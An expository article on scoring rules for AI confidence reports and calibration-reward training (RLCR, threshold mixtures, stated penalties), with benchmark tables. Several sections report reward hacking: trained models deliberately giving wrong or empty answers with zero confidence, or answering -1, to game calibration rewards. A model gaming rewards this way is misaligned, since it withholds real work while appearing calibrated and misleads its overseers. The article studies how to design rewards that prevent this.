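An evaluation can miss serious overconfidence if it measures only the average distance between reported confidence and the correct value, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. In *BAS*, Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) compare two imaginary models that each give two right and two wrong answers. Model A reports 0.7 on both right answers and 0.3 on both wrong ones. Model B reports 0.9 on both right answers, 0.01 on one wrong answer and 0.99 on the other. The average distance is 0.30 for both, although model B reported near-certainty in a wrong answer. The average Brier score is worse for B, at −0.25 compared with −0.09 for A (own arithmetic).

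### Savage's convex curve

The Brier, logarithmic and spherical scores belong to an infinite family. Leonard Savage described the family in his 1971 paper *Elicitation of Personal Probabilities and Expectations*, and Gneiting and Raftery later made his result rigorous.

On a graph of expected score against q, each fixed report c gives a straight line from g(c) at q = 0 to f(c) at q = 1. The best report for a given q is the one whose line is highest at that point. The expected scores of honest reports, where c = q, form a curve G(q). Under a proper rule, the line for a report of c touches this curve at q = c and never rises above it. Only a convex curve, one that never bends downward, has such a line at every point.

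The reverse also holds, so a designer can start from any convex curve G, apart from technical conditions, and read off a proper rule:

- right answer: f(c) = G(c) + (1 − c)G′(c)
- wrong answer: g(c) = G(c) − cG′(c)

Here G′(c) is the slope of the curve at c. For the Brier score, G(q) = q² − q and the slope is 2q − 1. Putting these into the formulas gives back −(1 − c)² and −c² (own derivation). The line for a report of 0.6 runs from −0.36 at q = 0 to −0.16 at q = 1. It touches the curve at q = 0.6, where both are −0.24. If q is 0.9, the line is at −0.18 and the curve at −0.09, so the dishonest report lowers the expected score by 0.09, the square of the 0.3 difference between q and the report.

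A proper rule is strictly proper exactly when its curve has no straight parts. If part of the curve is straight, a single line touches it along that whole stretch, so all the reports there tie. The graph also shows that as c rises, the score for a right answer rises and the score for a wrong answer falls.

### Schervish's mixture of thresholds

Savage's result leaves a designer with endless valid rules and no reason to prefer one. *A General Method for Comparing Probability Assessors* (Schervish, 1989) presents a way to compare forecasters that includes, as special cases, all proper scoring rules and all simple problems of choosing between two actions. This lets a designer interpret a scoring rule as a collection of decisions.

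Consider a user who accepts an answer only if c is above t. The user can make two kinds of mistake, and t fixes their relative cost. Rejecting a right answer costs 1 − t, and accepting a wrong one costs t. With t = 0.75, accepting a wrong answer is three times as bad, which matches the penalty λ = 3. Schervish's theorem, in the form that Gneiting and Raftery give, shows that a proper rule adds up these costs over all thresholds, with some weight v(t) on each:

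- right answer: f(c) = f(1) − ∫ (1 − t) v(t) dt, for t from c to 1
- wrong answer: g(c) = g(0) − ∫ t v(t) dt, for t from 0 to c

The model loses points for every user who would have rejected a right answer or accepted a wrong one. The rule is strictly proper if every interval of thresholds, however short, has some weight. The theorem requires continuity conditions, so it covers slightly fewer rules than the rigorous version of Savage's result. *Accuracy, Estimates, and Representation Results* (2024) gives an accessible proof under restrictive assumptions and explains how the two results are related.

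The weight v(t) is the rate at which the slope of Savage's curve changes at t, so thresholds where the curve bends sharply count more. For the Brier score, the weight is 2 everywhere. For the logarithmic score, it is 1/(t(1 − t)), which is 4 at t = 0.5, about 101 at t = 0.99, and grows without limit as t approaches 0 or 1 (own arithmetic).

### From an abstention penalty to a confidence score

The same idea turns the three-way reward into a way to score reported confidence. The reward from the earlier sections is 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −t/(1 − t) for an error. The model now always gives an answer and reports its confidence c. If c exceeds t, the scoring program gives the reward for a correct answer or an error, whichever applies. Otherwise, it treats the response as an abstention and gives 0.

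Instead of fixing t, the designer averages this reward over all thresholds, with a weight w(t). Only the thresholds below c contribute, because the others count as abstentions:

- right answer: f(c) = ∫ w(t) dt, for t from 0 to c
- wrong answer: g(c) = −∫ w(t) · t/(1 − t) dt, for t from 0 to c

With w(t) = 2(1 − t), the first integral is 2c − c², which equals 1 − (1 − c)². In the second, the factor 1 − t cancels, leaving −∫ 2t dt = −c². The result is the Brier score plus one point for a correct answer. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) used this reward to train models.

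With w(t) = 1, the first integral is c. The second integrand, t/(1 − t), equals 1/(1 − t) − 1, so its integral from 0 to c is −ln(1 − c) − c. A wrong answer receives the negative of this, c + ln(1 − c). Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues call the resulting score the Behavioral Alignment Score.

Honesty is the best policy under any such weight. Combining the two integrals gives an expected score of

∫ w(t) · (q − t)/(1 − t) dt, for t from 0 to c.

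The quantity inside the integral is positive when t is below q and negative when t is above it. Raising c towards q therefore adds gains from thresholds at which answering is worthwhile, while raising it past q adds losses. The expected score is highest at c = q, and Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues prove that no other report does as well if the weight is positive almost everywhere. If q is exactly 1, the expected score keeps rising as c approaches 1.

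This construction is Schervish's mixture on a different scale. Dividing his penalties of 1 − t and t by 1 − t gives 1 and t/(1 − t), so his weight v(t) equals w(t)/(1 − t) (own derivation). Tan and colleagues point out that Shuford, Albert and Massengill derived nearly the same integrals in 1966, in *Admissible probability measurement procedures*.

The scale also explains why two recent papers get different results. Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues and Wu, Liu and colleagues both treat all thresholds as equally likely, but the first group obtains c and c + ln(1 − c), while the second obtains the Brier form. The second group uses a bounded scale, with 1 for a correct answer, 2t − 1 for an abstention and −1 for an error. Subtracting 2t − 1 from all three gives 2(1 − t), 0 and −2t, which is the penalty scale multiplied by 2(1 − t) (own derivation). Weighting all thresholds equally on the bounded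 scale is therefore the same as weighting each by 2(1 − t) on the penalty scale. The gap between a right and a wrong answer on the bounded scale is 2 points whatever the user's threshold, whereas on the penalty scale a right answer always earns 1 point but an error loses 1 point at t = 0.5 and 99 points at t = 0.99.

### What the weight says about the stakes

Choosing w(t) means deciding whose mistakes matter most. Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues suggest weights of 2t and 3t² for settings where errors are dangerous. The table uses my own arithmetic to compare these with the two weights above. Each weight adds up to 1 over all thresholds, so a right answer with full confidence earns 1 point in every row.

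| Weight w(t) | Share of weight above t = 0.9 | Right, c = 0.9 | Wrong, c = 0.5 | Wrong, c = 0.9 | Wrong, c = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2(1 − t) | 1% | 0.99 | −0.25 | −0.81 | −0.98 |
| 1 | 10% | 0.90 | −0.19 | −1.40 | −3.62 |
| 2t | 19% | 0.81 | −0.14 | −2.00 | −6.25 |
| 3t² | 27% | 0.73 | −0.08 | −2.26 | −8.41 |

Under the Brier weight, a wrong answer at 0.99 confidence loses only slightly more than one at 0.9, because the thresholds between them carry little weight. Under 3t², the same step adds more than 6 points to the penalty. A wrong answer at 0.5 loses almost nothing in the last row, since most of the weight is on users who would have rejected it.

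A designer can work out the weight w(t) from what real users gain or lose from each outcome. The penalty scale values a correct answer at 1 for every user, so w(t) should be proportional to the number of users with threshold t multiplied by what a correct answer is worth to them (own derivation). In the earlier programming example, a correct patch saved 50 minutes compared with an admission, with or without tests to catch wrong patches. Each programmer therefore contributes a weight of 50, at t = 0.75 without the tests and at about t = 0.17 with them.

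The weight also determines whether overstating or understating confidence loses more points. At q = 0.6, the Brier score deducts 0.09 for a report that is 0.3 too high or 0.3 too low. With w(t) = 1, the expected score is 0.23 for the honest report, 0.16 for a report of 0.3 and −0.02 for a report of 0.9, so overstating lowers the score more than three times as much as understating (own arithmetic). Tan and colleagues define a range of rules, from those that penalize overconfidence most to those that penalize underconfidence most. At the underconfidence end, the weight is concentrated near t = 0 and the rule approaches binary grading, under which a model does best to answer however unsure it is.

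The logarithmic score also penalizes overconfident errors without limit, but it gives the same penalty to a right answer reported with equally misplaced doubt. Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues illustrate this with another pair of models that each get two of four questions right. One reports 0.01 on a right answer, and the other reports 0.99 on a wrong answer. Their remaining reports are equally good, so both have the same average Brier and logarithmic scores. With w(t) = 1, however, the first averages 0.22 and the second −0.46. The first model would have led some users to discard a right answer, while the second would have led even very careful users to accept a wrong one.

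Real models can score very badly under these weights. Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues asked twelve models for answers and confidence reports. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, answered 11.7% of a set of competition mathematics problems correctly. It averaged −5.06 with w(t) = 1 and −13.61 with 3t², although reporting 0 on every problem would have scored 0. DeepSeek-R1's score on the same problems fell only from 0.45 to 0.33. The weight changed the gaps between models more than their ranking. DeepSeek-R1, Grok-3 and GPT-4o ranked in that order on the mathematics problems, medical questions and short factual questions under all three weights the researchers tried.

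When the penalty is unbounded, a few answers can decide the result. *Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (2026), which uses the score with w(t) = 1 to evaluate AI agents, notes that one failed attempt with near-certain confidence can dominate the average. It attributes the very low scores of its comparison methods to such cases. If a model reports exactly 1 and is wrong, its score is minus infinity, so a designer has to cap the reports. Tan and colleagues had models write a whole number from 0 to 100 and converted it to a value between about 0.005 and 0.995. A wrong answer at the top of that range scores −4.3, which cancels slightly more than four right answers at the same confidence (own arithmetic). They also prove that rounding does little harm, because a model that can choose only from a fixed list of numbers does best with one of the two on either side of q, or with the nearest end of the list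 if q lies outside it.

### Why one threshold cannot fix the number

The three-way reward from the earlier sections puts all its weight on a single threshold. With t = 0.75, a report above 0.75 earns 1 if the answer is right and loses 3 if it is wrong, and any other report earns 0. If q is 0.6, every report up to 0.75 has an expected score of 0, and every higher report has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6. The honest report of 0.6 gets the best expected score, so the rule is proper, but a report of 0.1 gets the same score, so the rule is not strictly proper. If q is 0.9, all reports above 0.75 have the same expected score of 0.6 (own derivation).

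On Savage's graph, the curve for this rule is flat up to the threshold, q = 0.75, and then rises in a straight line to 1. Training with this rule therefore rewards a model for placing c on the correct side of 0.75, but where c falls on that side doesn't affect the score. The model could get the best expected score by reporting only 0 or 1.

With weight on several thresholds, such as 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, a model has to report which of four ranges contains q, but any two reports within the same range get the same expected score. Only a rule with some weight in every interval gives q itself a higher expected score than any other report. Whether this extra precision is useful depends on who reads the report. If every user has the same threshold, it never changes a decision, and a fixed reward for abstaining is enough (own remark).

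### What the report measures when the grader makes mistakes

A proper rule rewards the model for predicting its mark, which is the same as predicting correctness only if the grader is reliable. Suppose again that the grader passes wrong answers at rate e and fails correct ones at rate d. The report with the highest expected score is then the probability that the grader passes the answer,

c = e + q(1 − d − e).

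With e = 0.2 and d = 0, a model whose answer has a 70% chance of being right does best by reporting 0.76. A user with a threshold of 0.75 will accept the answer, although they would have rejected it if the model had reported q honestly. A faulty grader shifts the threshold in the same way under a three-way reward, but here the designer can correct the shift after training. Anyone who knows both error rates can recover q as (c − e)/(1 − d − e), which turns the 0.76 back into 0.7 (own derivation).

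## Rewarding honest confidence without rewarding wrong answers

A model scored only on its confidence report can do well by giving a wrong answer on purpose and reporting c = 0. Under the Brier score, this scores 0, the highest possible score, while an honest report of 0.9 on an answer with a 90% chance of being correct averages −0.09. Tan and colleagues call this strategy confidence reward hacking.

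Models trained only to report accurate confidence can learn to give wrong answers with zero confidence. Damani and colleagues took a model that had been trained with binary reward to answer 63.0% of questions correctly on HotpotQA, a test that requires combining facts from several paragraphs. They then trained it further on the Brier score alone. Its accuracy dropped to zero, and it gave empty or trivial answers with a confidence of 0, which made it perfectly calibrated. Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on four datasets with either the Brier or the logarithmic score alone, and it never got more than 0.03% of answers right.

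### How much a correct answer must be worth

The remedy is to add one point for a correct answer. If k is the weight of the Brier penalty, a right answer then scores 1 − k(1 − c)² and a wrong one −kc². With an honest report, the expected reward is

q − kq(1 − q).

The table shows its value for several weights (own arithmetic).

| Weight k | q = 0 | q = 0.1 | q = 0.25 | q = 0.5 | q = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
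| 0.5 | 0 | 0.055 | 0.156 | 0.375 | 0.656 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.010 | 0.063 | 0.250 | 0.563 |
| 2 | 0 | −0.080 | −0.125 | 0 | 0.375 |
| 4 | 0 | −0.260 | −0.500 | −0.500 | 0 |

The slope of this expression is 1 − k + 2kq. At q = 0 it equals 1 − k, so the expected reward rises with q everywhere only if k is at most 1. With k = 2, the expected reward falls until q reaches 0.25 and stays negative until q reaches 0.5. A model with a 40% chance of being right then does better to write nonsense and report a confidence of 0. Any dip in the curve creates a similar incentive, because a model can always lower its chance of being right by writing nonsense some of the time.

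Damani and colleagues use k = 1 and call the method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. They prove that reporting confidence honestly maximizes the expected reward for any given answer, and that among honestly reported answers, the one most likely to be right has the highest expected reward. A proper rule alone doesn't guarantee the second result. In the notation of the previous section, where f(c) is the score for a right answer and g(c) the score for a wrong one, the slope of the honest expected reward at q is f(q) − g(q), so an answer more likely to be right raises the expected reward only where a right answer scores higher than a wrong one given with the same confidence.

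The logarithmic score fails this test however small its weight k. If a correct answer gets an extra point, the gap between right and wrong is 1 + k ln(c/(1 − c)), which falls without limit as the reported confidence c approaches 0. In practice, a lower bound on the reports solves the problem. Tan and colleagues allowed no report below 1/202, and with k = 1/ln 202, or about 0.19, the gap is positive at every allowed value.

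Tan and colleagues also describe all the smooth rules that cannot be gamed in this way. Each rule must be proper, and when confidence is almost zero, a correct answer must score at least as high as a wrong one. Checking that one point is enough because, under a proper rule, f never falls and g never rises as c increases, so the gap between them is smallest at c = 0. These rules are the threshold mixtures of the previous section, plus an optional fixed bonus for being right. A mixture gives right and wrong answers the same score of 0 at c = 0, so it always meets the second condition.

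A scoring rule can pass the test and still give little reward for trying. With k = 1, the honest expected reward is q², so raising q from 0 to 0.1 adds only 0.01, compared with 0.1 under binary grading. A small length penalty would cancel that gain. With k = 0.5, the same improvement adds 0.055, but the penalty for misreporting, k(c − q)², is half as large (own derivation). A designer who worries about models giving up on hard questions should choose k well below 1 and accept a weaker incentive for calibration.

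### When models find the loophole

Damani and colleagues built a game to test the logarithmic score. Each task has five options with unknown probabilities. The model sees up to five past draws, predicts the next one and reports its confidence. It may also answer −1, which is never right, with confidence 0. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 10,000 such tasks. With RLCR, it predicted 34.4% of draws correctly and was well calibrated. When they replaced RLCR's Brier score with the logarithmic one, the model answered −1 almost every time. With a full-weight logarithmic penalty, an honest attempt has a positive expected reward only if its chance of being right, q, is above about 0.65, and these draws were rarely that predictable.

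The same logarithmic reward did not cause this damage on HotpotQA, where the model answered 59.5% of questions correctly, compared with 62.1% for RLCR, and showed no sign of gaming the reward. Damani and colleagues suggest that such gaming depends on the data and the size of the model.

Tan and colleagues found it on ordinary datasets. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on the mathematics datasets BigMath and DeepMath-103K, on HotpotQA, and on HotpotQA-Modified, which omits two of the source paragraphs for each question. A question becomes harder if the missing paragraphs contained the evidence needed to answer it. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

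| Reward | BigMath, hard | DeepMath, hard | HotpotQA-Modified, easy / medium / hard | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 32.3 | 41.9 | 62.7 / 42.5 / 21.0 | 65.7 |
| Correctness + Brier, k = 1 | 31.2 | 39.8 | 63.2 / 41.8 / 20.3 | 65.0 |
| Correctness + Brier, k = 2 | 31.9 | 0.0 | 53.0 / 23.2 / 9.6 | 65.1 |
| Correctness + log, k = 1 | 27.5 | 0.0 | 20.2 / 6.2 / 2.0 | 64.7 |
| Correctness + log, k = 0.19 | 31.4 | 42.6 | 62.7 / 42.0 / 20.9 | 65.4 |
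| Threshold mixture, w(t) = 1 | 31.7 | 29.2 | 61.1 / 40.0 / 19.2 | 64.4 |

The results on HotpotQA-Modified closely follow the theory. Doubling the Brier weight from 1 to 2 roughly halves the model's correct answers on hard questions. Compared with correctness-only reward, a weight of 2 loses 16% of correct answers on easy questions, 45% on medium ones and 54% on hard ones (own arithmetic). The logarithmic reward with k = 1 has a higher break-even point and loses more correct answers. Tan and colleagues warn that a model could abandon its hard questions while its overall accuracy still rose during training, so these losses are easy to miss.

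The other datasets fit this pattern less well. With k = 2, the model stopped answering DeepMath problems altogether but hardly changed on BigMath, even on hard problems that it got right only a third of the time. Tan and colleagues leave open exactly when hacking occurs. A model that can't yet distinguish its good answers from its bad ones may learn to either answer or abstain on the whole dataset. Its accuracy on DeepMath was mostly below the 0.5 break-even point, so abstaining on every problem would have scored higher than answering them all, whereas on HotpotQA it was right about two-thirds of the time (own remark).

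The last row of the table also fits the theory poorly. This reward can't be gamed, and Tan and colleagues describe accuracy under such rewards as largely similar to accuracy under correctness-only reward. Yet on DeepMath it lowered the model's accuracy by 13 points on the hard problems and 20 on the easy ones. A weak incentive to try may be part of the reason. By my calculation, an honest attempt at q = 0.4 earns about 0.09 under this rule, compared with 0.16 under RLCR and 0.4 under binary grading.

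### A heavy penalty works like a reward for abstaining

Tan and colleagues trained a model with rewards that could be gamed, and by the end of training it sometimes answered "Unknown" with confidence 0. Their grader marks that answer wrong, and it doesn't improve accuracy, but it may be the right behavior if the designer wants the model to admit failure.

With a Brier weight of k, an honest attempt has a positive expected reward only if q is above 1 − 1/k. Setting k = 1/(1 − t), which equals 1 + λ, puts this break-even point at the designer's chosen threshold t. With k = 4, for example, the model does best to give up below q = 0.75 and to report its confidence honestly above it (own derivation). A single rule can therefore serve as both a three-way reward and a confidence score.

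The rule gives the same score to "Unknown" as to a made-up answer with confidence 0. A reader who checks the confidence will rely on neither, but one who ignores it may believe the made-up answer. The designer can make "Unknown" score higher by deducting a small fixed amount from every wrong answer but not from abstentions. This leaves the best confidence report unchanged and slightly raises the confidence threshold for answering (own derivation).

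Tan and colleagues propose a related construction that starts from a rule that can't be gamed. They choose a confidence level p, then subtract f(p) from the score for every right answer and g(p) from the score for every wrong one. The honest expected reward then falls as q rises to p and increases beyond it. They present p as the threshold below which abstaining is better, but the threshold is different if an abstention counts as a wrong answer with confidence 0. Applied to RLCR, the construction makes the honest expected reward (q − p)² and the reward for abstaining p², so answering is better only when q is above 2p. A designer who wants a threshold of 0.75 should therefore set p to 0.375, and any p of 0.5 or more would make abstaining at least as good as answering on every question (own derivation).

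If a question lacks the information needed to answer it, the model could say "not enough information" with full confidence, or guess with confidence near 0 and point out what is missing. Either could be honest. No formula settles which is better, so the reward favors whichever one the grader is set up to count as correct.

### What RLCR achieved

Damani and colleagues used RLCR to train Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each with none, one or both of its evidence paragraphs removed. The model reasoned, answered, analyzed its uncertainty and then stated its confidence as a number. The researchers used GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation. For comparison, they trained one model with binary reward and asked it for its confidence afterwards. They also trained a classifier of the same size to predict whether that model's answers were right. The six other tests in the table cover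 trivia, science, common sense and mathematics. Lower calibration error is better.

| Trained on HotpotQA | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Calibration error, HotpotQA | Accuracy, six other tests | Calibration error, six other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Binary reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Binary reward and classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
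| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

On HotpotQA, adding the calibration term lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point, which supports the theorem. On the other tests, training with binary reward worsened calibration, while RLCR nearly halved the original calibration error. The remaining error of 0.21 is still large for anyone who wants to apply a threshold of 0.75 to a new kind of question.

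If the RLCR model had reported its average accuracy, 0.621, as its confidence on every HotpotQA question, its calibration error would have been 0 and its average squared error 0.235 (own arithmetic). Its actual squared error was 0.21, only slightly better. The chance that a randomly chosen right answer had a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one was 0.69 for RLCR and 0.50, no better than a coin toss, for the model trained with binary reward. RLCR's confidence reports were spread over the whole range, while nearly all of the other model's were between 0.9 and 1.

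Results for other models varied. On HotpotQA, OLMo-2-7B had a calibration error of 0.38 when trained with binary reward and 0.09 with RLCR. For Qwen3-8B, the error fell only from 0.36 to 0.23. The RLCR-trained Qwen3-8B had a squared error of 0.28, which by my calculation would have been lower if the model had always reported its average accuracy as its confidence.

When Qwen2.5-7B was trained on mathematics instead, RLCR matched binary reward on accuracy (72.7% compared with 72.9%) and reduced calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10. The separate classifier did equally well here. Damani and colleagues also prepared the model with 500 written analyses of uncertainty from DeepSeek-R1. This improved calibration further, but accuracy on tests outside mathematics fell from 50.9% with RLCR alone to 43.8%. The model often found the right answer in its reasoning and then put an unrelated number in the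 answer field. Adding an instruction not to do this to the prompt raised accuracy to 49.8%.

Most of the benefit came from the reward, not the written analysis. When the RLCR model skipped the analysis, its calibration error on HotpotQA rose only from 0.03 to 0.09, and its responses were less than half as long. Asking the model trained with binary reward to write the same analysis lowered its error only from 0.37 to 0.34.

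Damani and colleagues also trained a model with a fixed reward of 0.5 for abstaining, then told it never to abstain and asked for its confidence. Its accuracy matched RLCR's at 62.1%, but its calibration error was 0.31, as one would expect from a reward with a single threshold.

### From overconfident to underconfident rewards

If a model could work out q exactly, every strictly proper reward would lead it to the same report. Real models make errors in estimating q, and rewards differ in whether they penalize overstating or understating it more. Tan and colleagues say a reward has an overconfidence bias if overstating q by some amount always loses less than understating it by the same amount, and an underconfidence bias if the reverse holds. A parameter (also called k in their paper) sets how biased each reward in their range is.

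The table gives the expected loss from reporting 0.9 or 0.3 when q is 0.6 (own arithmetic). All the rewards use the same scale, on which a wrong answer with no confidence scores 0 and a right answer with full confidence scores 1.

| Reward, from overconfident to underconfident | Loss from reporting 0.9 | Loss from reporting 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0 | 0 |
| Overconfidence-1000 | 0.010 | 0.020 |
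| Overconfidence-4 | 0.043 | 0.069 |
| RLCR | 0.090 | 0.090 |
| Underconfidence-4 | 0.171 | 0.089 |
| Threshold mixture, w(t) = 1 | 0.255 | 0.076 |

The pattern follows from Schervish's weights on users' thresholds. The overconfident rewards put more weight on low thresholds, which increases the penalty for understating confidence, while the underconfident ones put more weight on high thresholds. Correctness-only reward ignores the reported confidence, so it has no bias by the formal definition, but Tan and colleagues place it at the extreme that the overconfident rewards approach.

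They trained three small models, Qwen2.5-3B, Qwen3-4B and Gemma 4 E2B, and compared each one's accuracy with its average confidence. Rewards later in the list generally produced less overconfident models. On BigMath, the correctness-only reward produced the most overconfident model, Overconfidence-1000 produced a slightly less overconfident one, and RLCR and the threshold mixture both produced well-calibrated ones. The exception was Qwen3-4B on DeepMath, where many responses counted as wrong because their format was invalid.

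The reward at the underconfident end may encourage honest admissions, because when a model understates its confidence, that confidence will more often fall below a user's threshold when the model is unsure. But that reward also reduced accuracy on DeepMath, so RLCR or a mild underconfidence bias is a safer place to start (own remark).

### Training the report without touching the answer

A designer can also prevent hacking by keeping the score for confidence from influencing the answer. Damani and colleagues took the model they had already trained on binary reward and applied the Brier score only to the text after the answer, where the model analyzes its uncertainty and states its confidence. Accuracy stayed at 62.0% instead of falling to zero, and the calibration error on HotpotQA was 0.08. On the other tests it was 0.25, slightly worse than RLCR's 0.21. They suggest that the earlier training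 may have left a poor starting point, or that learning to answer and learning to judge answers help each other.

Damani and colleagues credit *Rewarding Doubt* (Stangel, Bani-Harouni and colleagues, 2025) with showing that applying the reward only to the stated confidence, and not to the answer, stabilizes training and preserves accuracy. That method uses reinforcement learning with a clipped logarithmic score and rewards only calibration. Damani and colleagues note that its tests did not involve long reasoning, and warn that a larger model could exploit such a reward if it also applied to the answer.

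*ConfTuner* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) does not use reinforcement learning. After answering a question, the model begins a line with "Confidence:" and assigns a probability to each possible next token, including the whole numbers from 0 to 100. The training loss is the average squared difference between each number, read as a percentage, and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average is weighted by the probability the model gave each number. If the model puts 70% of its probability on "90" and 30% on "50", and the answer is wrong, the loss is 0.7 × 0.81 + 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.642 (own arithmetic).

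Li and colleagues prove that the expected loss is lowest when the model puts all its probability on the number closest to q. The method needs only one answer per question and no estimate of the right confidence. The loss scores an answer the model has already written, so it does not reward choosing a worse one, although training the confidence token could still change later answers through shared weights (own remark).

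Three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters were trained on HotpotQA and tested on that dataset and four others. The figures are calibration errors.

| Model | HotpotQA, before | HotpotQA, after | Average of five tests, before | Average of five tests, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.48 | 0.04 | 0.28 | 0.11 |
| Ministral-8B | 0.68 | 0.10 | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.29 |

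Qwen improved much less than the others and remained badly overconfident even on the dataset it had trained on. Although the models were trained only to express confidence as percentages, their ratings of "high", "medium" or "low" also separated right from wrong answers better than those from the comparison methods.

### Whether stated confidence tracks correctness

All these methods assume that a model's reported confidence can come to reflect its chance of being right. Kumaran and colleagues (2026) argue, however, that reported confidence follows a model's commitment to its answer more than the answer's correctness. If so, a model that is committed to a wrong answer will report high confidence and will admit failure only when it is visibly undecided.

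Some of Damani and colleagues' results support this. One of their comparison methods measured confidence by the probability that the model trained with binary reward gave to the words of its own answer. This probability was far too high, with a calibration error of 0.36 on HotpotQA, because the model had usually settled on an answer during its reasoning. Yet it ranked right answers above wrong ones slightly better than RLCR's stated confidence did, scoring 0.72 compared with 0.69. On the six other tests it ranked them less well, scoring 0.60 compared with RLCR's 0.68. How strongly a model commits to an answer seems to be a fair guide to correctness on familiar questions but a poor one on others.

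For a more direct test, Damani and colleagues looked at the model's confidence in contradictory answers. They sampled several responses to each question, averaged the confidence the model gave each distinct answer, and added up the averages. If only one answer can be right, the total should not exceed 1, but a model that reports how committed it is to an answer, rather than how likely the answer is to be right, could give 0.9 to each of three incompatible answers. For RLCR, the totals clustered around 1 on HotpotQA. On unfamiliar datasets they exceeded 1, though by less than for the model trained with binary reward. The RLCR reward therefore moved the reported confidence towards real probabilities, most successfully on the kind of question the model had trained on.

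A model's stated confidence is already useful for choosing between answers. When Damani and colleagues weighted each of several sampled answers by its stated confidence, the winning answer was right more often than under a plain majority vote. Deciding when to admit failure requires more, because the confidence values themselves must be accurate, not just their order. A model can also look well calibrated on average when its confidence does not help separate right answers from wrong ones. On CommonsenseQA, where every method was right about 90% of the time, the model trained with binary reward appeared well calibrated only because it reported between 85% and 100% confidence on every question.

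## Telling the model what an error will cost

When a model reports its confidence, the user applies a threshold after the model has answered. A designer can instead describe the scoring in the prompt and let the model decide whether to answer. Kalai and colleagues call a question that includes this description an "open rubric". They propose adding these descriptions to existing benchmarks because separate hallucination tests rarely appear on leaderboards.

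A designer who wants a threshold of t = 0.75 can tell the model that a correct answer earns full credit, "I don't know" earns 75% credit and a wrong answer earns nothing, so it should answer only if it is more than 75% likely to be right. An equivalent rule gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −3 for an error. For an ordinary accuracy test, the designer can tell the model that only correct answers earn credit and ask for its best guess.

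Graders have long used error penalties, but they usually apply them after a language model has answered, without stating them in the prompt. If the prompt states the penalty, the same model can guess in an exam and abstain where errors do more harm, as students do. A designer can also ask the same question with several different penalties and check whether the model abstains more often as the penalty rises.

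### Four frontier models on SimpleQA

Kalai and colleagues tested whether stated scoring would encourage a developer to adopt a method that reduces hallucinations. They gave the 4,326 SimpleQA questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, with and without a consistency check. In the check, the model writes two independent responses and judges whether they agree. If they do, it submits the first; otherwise it abstains.

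The table shows each model's average score without the check and then with it. "Unstated" means that the prompt contained only the question.

| Model | Unstated, λ = 0 | Unstated, λ = 1 | Stated, λ = 0 | Stated, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
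| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The first column is ordinary accuracy. The check lowers it for every model, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the check. Subtracting the second column from the first gives the error rate. For Gemini 3 Pro, the check reduced errors from 28% to 9% of questions and correct answers from 71% to 61% (own arithmetic).

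When the scoring is stated, the check raises all four scores at both penalties. But an unstated penalty of 1 already favors the check for every model, so the penalty alone is enough to reverse the incentive. Stating the scoring adds a gain of only 0.01 or 0.02 at λ = 0, and that gain comes from a different procedure. Abstaining is pointless when errors carry no penalty, so Kalai and colleagues replaced the check at λ = 0 with a prompt to pick the better of the two responses.

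The models' scores without the check also changed with the instructions. Stating a penalty of 1 raised Grok 4's score from 0.02 to 0.22 and GPT-5's from 0.05 to 0.18. Claude Opus 4.5 abstained on about a third of the questions, by my calculation, when the prompt didn't state the scoring. Its accuracy rose from 0.37 to 0.46 when the prompt asked for a best guess.

Kalai and colleagues also tried penalties of 3 and 9. The models generally abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but not enough. Without the check, all four scored below zero at both penalties, so they would have done better by always abstaining. A negative score means that fewer than 75% of the answers a model gave were right at λ = 3, and fewer than 90% at λ = 9 (own derivation). The check improved the scores at these penalties too.

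This experiment is about choosing between methods. No model was trained, so it can't show that training with stated scoring would teach a model to follow a threshold. It also tested only one kind of question and one simple check, which needs three model calls per answer.

### How finished models respond to stated penalties

In other tests, models responded much less to the stated scoring. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, set penalties for wrong answers from 0.1 to 100 for ten models, including Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2. The models could answer or abstain, and they also reported their confidence. Their abstention rates hardly changed with the penalty. On Humanity's Last Exam, with penalties of 10 or more, only 12% to 62% of a model's decisions, depending on the model, matched what its reported confidence implied.

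Wang and colleagues then used a simple rule to decide for the models, keeping an answer only if the reported confidence was at least λ/(1 + λ). On a scale adjusted for the size of the penalty, this raised GPT-5-mini's average score from −0.54 to −0.09 and GPT-5-nano's from −0.69 to almost 0. All ten models improved, but none reached 0, the score for always abstaining, because their confidence was too high. Telling the models to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference.

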